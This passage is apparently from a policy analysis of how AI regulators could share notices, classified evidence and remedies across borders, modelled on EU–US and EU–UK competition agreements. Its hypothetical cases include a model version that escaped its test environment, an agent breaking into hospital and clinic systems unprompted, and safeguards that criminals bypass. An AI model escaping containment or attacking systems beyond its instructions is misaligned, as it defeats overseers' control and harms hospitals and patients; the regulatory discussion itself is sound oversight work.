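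The implementing act has a similar arrangement for companies. When the Commission opens its file to a developer, it can limit access to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass the documents on to their client. It can also require them to read some documents on its premises. Foreign officials could accept the same conditions when they read the most sensitive test results.

### When nobody at the regulator has clearance

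Sharing at the classified level works only if someone at the receiving authority is cleared to read the material. Many regulators that deal with AI started out in consumer protection, data protection or competition, and may have no staff with security clearance. Clearing an official can take months, and governments normally also need an agreement on protecting each other's secrets.

If a US agency sent a small European regulator a classified annex about a dangerous model, the annex would probably go to the country's intelligence service, which might never tell the regulator about it. Even if the intelligence service told the regulator to take the danger seriously, the regulator would struggle to justify an order against the developer, because the developer could ask a court to see the evidence.

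The AI Act could produce a similar problem. For certain high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities have built themselves, the technical documents stay on those authorities' premises. A market surveillance authority can demand access, but only its staff with security clearance may read the documents. An authority with no cleared staff therefore couldn't use its right of access.

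Every classified annex to an AI notice should end with a few sentences that the regulator may read and act on. Intelligence agencies often do something similar, putting a less classified version below a line in a secret report so that the recipient can tear it off and pass it on. Officials tend to classify too much because nobody blames them for keeping a secret, so the sender should also ask whether the recipient would decide anything differently without the secret part. If not, the sender should leave that part out.

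Each receiving regulator should have at least two people with clearance, in case one is on holiday. A country that can't afford this could name somebody at its cybersecurity centre to read annexes for the regulator, as long as that person has permission to tell the regulator what to do.

### Refusing to share on security grounds

An authority may refuse to share because the information is too dangerous or because it doesn't trust the recipient to protect it. Under Article 6(5) of the EU–UK agreement, it wouldn't have to give a reason. For AI, this freedom is sensible but easy to abuse, because the other side can't tell whether an authority citing "national security" is responding to a real danger, avoiding embarrassment about its own government's use of the model, or protecting a domestic company.

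The Cyber Resilience Act offers a better model for refusing a particular recipient, because the recipient learns what it needs to fix. A national team may withhold a report from a counterpart that has suffered a cybersecurity incident that casts doubt on its ability to keep the report secret. The team may also withhold the report if it has sufficient reason to believe that the counterpart's protection is inadequate, for example because of outdated software or a serious lack of resources. It can wait to share the report until the counterpart says it has restored confidentiality or proves that it has fixed the shortcomings.

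An AI agreement could require any authority that refuses to share details to disclose at least the model, the general type of hazard and the fact that it is withholding something for security reasons. It should also require a date for reviewing the refusal. In rare cases even the model's name could reveal too much, and the authority would have to omit it. But a government that receives no message will assume there is nothing to worry about, which is worse than knowing that an ally is withholding information.

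Rules of this kind would not help between governments that see each other as rivals. A finding about how to get past a model's safeguards would interest an intelligence agency as much as a regulator, and better software at the regulator won't reassure a sender that distrusts the whole government. The sender could still share the open part of the notification.

### Channels safer than email

Article 13 of the EU–UK agreement, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026), leaves the authorities to agree on any channel safer than email and doesn't suggest one. Authorities that have worked together for years can settle this in a phone call, but an AI regulator that urgently needs to send severity figures to a foreign counterpart won't want to negotiate encryption first.

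Ordinary email is a poor way to send restricted material. A mistyped address can deliver it to a stranger, copies remain on several servers, and the recipient can easily forward it. In an AI case, an agent or its operator may also be able to read emails about the investigation if either has broken into the mail system of the developer or the authority.

The two sides should therefore choose an encrypted channel and exchange keys before they need to use it, then send a test message at least once a year. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message, would be a reasonable minimum for the restricted level. Each official should have a personal account protected by a second login step, as users of ENISA's reporting platform already do. A shared platform would be more convenient than separate channels between every pair of authorities, but it would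 put many governments' secrets in one place. EU rules allow for this risk by letting national teams stop sending reports through ENISA's platform if an incident has compromised it.

Encryption hides a message but doesn't by itself prove who wrote it. For documents in AI Act cases, the implementing act requires a qualified electronic signature, which is a digital signature that meets EU legal standards. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as not received. A regulator in Canberra may not have a signature of this kind, so an agreement would have to specify which foreign signatures count, or a genuine warning could be rejected because of its signature.

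The sender can also calculate an attachment's fingerprint and read it out over the telephone, calling a number the two sides exchanged earlier. If the recipient calculates the same fingerprint, nobody has altered the file on the way.

The channel will sometimes be down when it is urgently needed. The implementing act then lets senders use registered mail, or deliver by hand if mail is impossible or exceedingly difficult. For a foreign counterpart, an embassy courier could carry the restricted part while the sender passes on the open part by telephone.

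## What the receiving authority does with a notice

Once a notice arrives, the receiving authority has to work out what the case means for its own country. Four questions cover most of this:

- Would the action affect users, companies or security at home?
- May the developer have broken the recipient's own law?
- Would the planned remedy conflict with one of the recipient's own orders?
- Does the recipient hold evidence that matters to the case?

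Suppose the AI Office tells the FTC that it might order a Californian developer to delete a model version that broke out of its test environment. The developer never released that version, so deleting it wouldn't affect American users. But the developer had told its customers that its tests were sealed off, which may have been deceptive under US law. The FTC has also told the developer to preserve the version as evidence, so the developer couldn't obey both orders. And the FTC has test records that the AI Office hasn't seen.

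The FTC would then have reason to open its own inquiry, offer the records if the law allows, and ask to consult about the deletion. The consultation is urgent because the developer can't undo a deletion. It should be short, since the developer could keep one sealed copy on an offline machine until both cases end.

The table shows how a recipient might respond to different findings, and what the notifying authority would then have to do if the two competition agreements covered AI law.

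| What the recipient finds | Response | Duty under the 1991 agreement | Duty under the EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect at home | No action | None, apart from any later notices | None |
| An effect the sender may not know about | Comments | Take the recipient's important interests into account | Give them careful consideration |
| Conflicting orders, or an unclear notice | Consultation | Consult promptly and explain its reasoning | No separate duty to consult |
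| A related case of its own | Coordinated steps | None until both sides agree | None until both sides agree |
| A possible breach of its own law | Its own inquiry | Assist, as far as its laws, interests and resources allow | None |
| Serious harm from the planned remedy | Request for accommodation | Weigh six factors in seeking an accommodation | Make all reasonable efforts to reach one |

A recipient that decides not to act should still reply in a line or two, because otherwise the sender can't tell whether anyone has read the notice. A recipient may decide not to act because another authority has already solved the problem. *The EC-US Cooperation Agreement* (Tritell and Parisi, 2012) reports that Canada's Competition Bureau did not challenge Procter & Gamble's purchase of Gillette in 2005 because remedies ordered elsewhere had resolved its concerns.

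Article III(4) of the 1991 text published by the US Department of Justice covers evidence separately and requires each side to supply relevant information the other requests, within the limits of its own confidentiality rules. Under the EU–UK agreement, the authority that holds the information decides whether to share it.

### What the comity articles require

Article 5(1) of the EU–UK agreement, as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, requires authorities to give "careful consideration" to each other's important interests, but only as far as their own laws and important interests permit. If a case may harm the other side's interests, Article 5(2) requires "all reasonable efforts to arrive at an appropriate accommodation". Both sides have this duty, so a British regulator that asked for an exemption would have to be willing to compromise too. An authority that has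 seriously tried to reach an accommodation and failed can go ahead with its order.

Article 3 concerns the important interests of "the other Party", meaning the EU or the UK as a whole, while Article 5 refers to the interests of the competition authorities. If an AI agreement copied this difference, an official reluctant to act could argue that a health ministry's reliance on a model is not one of the interests of the regulator that received the notice. An AI agreement should use the wording of Article 3 in both places.

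Article VI of the 1991 agreement requires each side to consider the other's important interests when it decides whether to open a case, how wide to make it, and which remedies or penalties to seek. Two of the six factors it lists would fit AI cases poorly. One is whether the people responsible intended to affect consumers, suppliers or competitors in the enforcing country. If an agent breaks into a hospital that nobody told it to attack, nobody intended that effect, which would weaken the enforcing authority's claim even though the harm occurred in its country. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The other factor is whether enforcement would defeat reasonable expectations, which could help a foreign hospital with a long-term contract to use the model.

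The 1991 agreement's greatest advantage over the EU–UK text is Article VII. A government that asks for a consultation must get one promptly, if necessary between the heads of the authorities, and the other side must be prepared to explain the specific results of applying the agreement's principles to the dispute. The EU–UK agreement provides only for a technical dialogue about how the agreement works. Under it, the UK could ask the Commission to change an order but couldn't demand an explanation if the Commission refused.

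Such consultations can go into some detail without a waiver. Tritell and Parisi, who were both FTC officials, explain that EU and US competition authorities may discuss their own staff's analysis, including possible remedies, and need the company's consent only to discuss what it submitted. The AI Office would have to check whether Article 78 of the AI Act allows the same.

### Coordinating cases, or asking the other side to act

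Coordination is optional under both agreements. Article IV of the 1991 text lists factors to consider: whether coordination would save resources, which authority can get the information more easily, whether both could still achieve their aims, and whether it would reduce the company's costs. In the escaped-model case, the FTC could interview staff in California while the AI Office tested the model. If the two sides agree to coordinate, each must act quickly and, as far as possible, consistently with the other's aims. Either can withdraw after giving notice. Article 4 of the EU–UK agreement also lets an authority limit or end coordination at any time by telling the others.

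A recipient may instead want the notifying authority to do more. Suppose a developer ran its test from Dublin, and the US learns from the notice that the agent also entered an American clinic's computers. Under the positive comity rules in Article V of the 1991 agreement, the US could ask the Commission to widen its case to cover the harm to the clinic. The Commission would have to consider the request and tell the US its decision. If it acted, it would also have to report the outcome and, where possible, significant interim developments. The Commission would be free to refuse, and the US could still bring its own case.

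A further EU–US agreement in 1998 allowed the requesting side to defer or suspend its own case while the other took the lead, though not in mergers. White & Case notes that the EU–UK agreement has no positive comity mechanism. A British regulator could still ask the Commission to act, but the Commission wouldn't have to tell the regulator its decision.

### What contact between authorities has achieved

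The most visible successes are between the EU and the UK. The Commission and the CMA carried out surprise inspections on the same day in the fragrance and construction chemicals sectors, and fined companies on the same day over the recycling of old vehicles. This coordination came before the 2026 agreement had taken effect, so it did not result from the agreement's duty to notify. A notice sent after the first publication would also come too late to arrange a joint surprise inspection, which has to stay secret until it begins.

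The record under the 1991 agreement is longer and better documented. In the Shell/Montedison merger, the companies dealt with the authorities one at a time. The Commission accepted commitments in June 1994, the FTC reached its own settlement in 1995, and the Commission had to revise those commitments in June 1996. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky asked how much easier it might have been if the two investigations had been coordinated. In later mergers, companies began to grant waivers and approach both authorities from the start.

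*Cooperation Between Merger Control Authorities of the EU and the U.S* (2006), a law journal article, describes some results of this cooperation. In Halliburton/Dresser, the Justice Department required the companies to sell certain businesses, after which the European Commission had no remaining concerns about the affected market. In WorldCom/Sprint, the department helped the Commission collect data on internet traffic and revenue from many American companies. WorldCom/Sprint may be the better precedent for AI, because much of the evidence about frontier developers is also in the US.

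One authority rarely leaves a problem entirely to the other. Tritell and Parisi explain that markets usually differ between countries, even when the same company operates in both. When Air Liquide tried to buy part of the gas company BOC, the Commission reached a settlement that mainly concerned BOC's European business. The FTC couldn't rely on that settlement because the affected American gas markets were separate. The companies eventually abandoned the deal.

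Developers often offer the same model in every country, so an AI regulator might rely on a foreign remedy more often. If the Commission made a developer repair a safeguard in the model it offers worldwide, another regulator could test the repair and close its own case. That regulator would still need its own remedy for a misleading advertisement or harm to a victim in its country.

### Why Boeing and GE/Honeywell still ended differently

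In 1997 the FTC and the European Commission reviewed Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival American aircraft maker. The FTC closed its investigation on 1 July without taking action, but on 30 July the European Commission approved the merger only with conditions. The authorities had notified each other repeatedly, and the US administration had lobbied for approval.

Contact did change the result in one important respect. Tritell and Parisi write that the Commission "considered and met" the US government's concerns about how some possible remedies would affect national defence. As FTC officials, they had an interest in presenting the agreement as a success, but they acknowledge that the two authorities reached different decisions. This is the closest precedent for a government that relies on a frontier model for its security. It suggests that such a government can succeed by raising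 a specific concern about a remedy, even when a request to drop the whole case would fail.

In 2001 the Justice Department cleared General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, and the European Commission blocked it. Each side accused the other of failing to cooperate. The 2006 article calls cooperation "minimal" in both this case and Boeing, which fits poorly with the thirteen notifications the two sides exchanged over Boeing. But it concludes that the authorities disagreed because their laws differed.

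At the time, the EU test was whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, while the US test was whether it would substantially lessen competition. A purchase can strengthen a company that is already dominant even if the rival it buys has almost stopped competing, so the two tests can give different results on the same facts. In GE/Honeywell, the Commission was also concerned that the merged company's wide range of products would give it an advantage over its rivals. The US had dropped this kind of analysis from its merger guidelines.

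Differences in law may not be the whole explanation. In 2005 an EU court upheld the Commission's decision on GE/Honeywell but found numerous mistakes in it and inadequate evidence for some of its findings. A counterpart authority that doubts a case can help expose such weaknesses before the decision, if the case team is willing to listen.

The disagreement led the two sides' joint working group on mergers, set up in 1999, to examine the type of merger involved. The group agreed best practices in 2002. The EU replaced its legal test in 2004. In later mergers that raised similar issues, such as Google's purchase of DoubleClick, the authorities reached consistent results.

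AI regulators can expect more disagreement than this, because the US has no federal frontier AI law that could be aligned with the EU's. But the disagreement may often do less damage. Companies can't easily complete only part of a global merger, so the stricter authority's decision usually determines the outcome everywhere. An AI developer, however, can withdraw a model in Europe and keep selling it in America, unless separating the two markets is too difficult or too slow.

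### When another government needs the model for cyber defence

In the next invented case, an agreement like the EU–UK one covers AI law. The AI Office has sent a notice that it plans to order a model off the EU market because criminals can easily get past its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals. The British government uses the same model to find flaws in health service software before attackers do.

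The British government first needs to know whether it would lose access to the model. The order covers only the EU, but the developer may find it quicker to withdraw the model everywhere. The US export directive of 12 June had a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban on foreign users covered even the company's foreign employees, so the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was meant only for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

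Neither account mentions a warning to the UK government. A warning could also have helped the US government, because the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic understood the US concern to be about a way around them. The institute held relevant test results, though they might not have changed the decision.

In the invented case, the easiest accommodation is to state in the order that it doesn't require withdrawal outside the EU. But the AI Office can't make the developer keep serving British users, so the British government should also call the developer.

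If the developer can't keep the model running for British users alone, the British government could ask for an exemption for named defenders. Whether this is safe depends on why the AI Office wants the model withdrawn. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, a vetted government team doesn't pose that danger. The AI Office could let the team use the model for 90 days while the government found a replacement, with the developer recording every session.

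An exemption would be much harder to justify if the model had been attacking computers without instructions. Vetting users wouldn't prevent this, and a cyber defence team would be connecting the model to the networks the team wanted to protect. The AI Office should then refuse the exemption and explain the danger as fully as it lawfully can. It could still help by letting the developer offer an older, safer version.

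In either case, the two sides should compare what each would lose. If criminals are using the model against hospitals this week and British defenders could switch to another within a month, the AI Office has the stronger argument for acting at once. If the British government doesn't want to reveal how much it relies on the model, it could say only that a public body uses the model for defensive work and needs 60 days to replace it. The AI Office may give less weight to a claim it can't check, however.

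### Pressure from the developer's home government

The political objection to notifying a developer's home government is that that government may try to stop the case. The Commission's fine against Google in July 2026 shows how quickly such pressure can build. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that on 21 July American lawmakers urged the president to open a trade investigation into the EU's digital laws. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the same day that EU enforcement posed a "real risk" to stable trade, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026).

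The next day, President Trump threatened tariffs and an investigation under Section 301, the American law on unfair foreign trade practices. He also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", Mason reports in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. Google said it had raised its concerns about recent Commission decisions and appreciated the administration's engagement. EU officials deny that their rules single out American companies.

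The outcome of the threat is less clear. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the investigation, was still calling for it to formally start, so it had probably not begun. The tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods that the US had proposed three days earlier shouldn't count as retaliation for the Google fine. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that they concern excess manufacturing capacity and help replace tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down.

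Even a threat that is never carried out might lead officials to choose a smaller fine or postpone a decision until after a trade meeting. The AI Office is also small, so answering Washington could take time away from the case. According to Soares, its regulation and compliance team had 34 people in July and its safety team had 38. Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Other developers would see if the Commission scaled back its first AI Act case after notifying Washington.

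Withholding notice doesn't keep the home government out of the case for long, because the developer can tell it. That government can then object to the lack of notice as well as to the action, and can more easily portray the action as an ambush. This could make retaliation more likely, although the evidence is thin. In the statements Mason quotes, Trump objected to the fines and didn't complain about a lack of warning. The harm to coordination is more certain, because the FTC can't offer evidence in a case it doesn't know about or take care to avoid issuing a conflicting order.

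On balance, the AI Office should notify the home government but consider only written comments from the receiving regulator that identify the interest at risk and the part of the remedy that threatens it. The defence concern in Boeing would qualify, but a tariff threat would not. None of the six factors in Article VI covers such a threat, though the list isn't exhaustive. The case team could pass any threats to the Commission's trade officials and continue its work.

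An AI agreement would also need to settle who can speak for a government. Article VI of the antitrust agreement treats policy statements by a country's "competent authorities" as a sign of its important interests, but the 2006 article points out that the agreement doesn't define what counts as one. When a group of American legislators objected to the Commission's Microsoft case, it was unclear whether their objection counted. An AI agreement could avoid this doubt if each government named one office whose comments the other must consider. The lawmakers' call of 21 July would then have had formal weight only if that office had adopted it.
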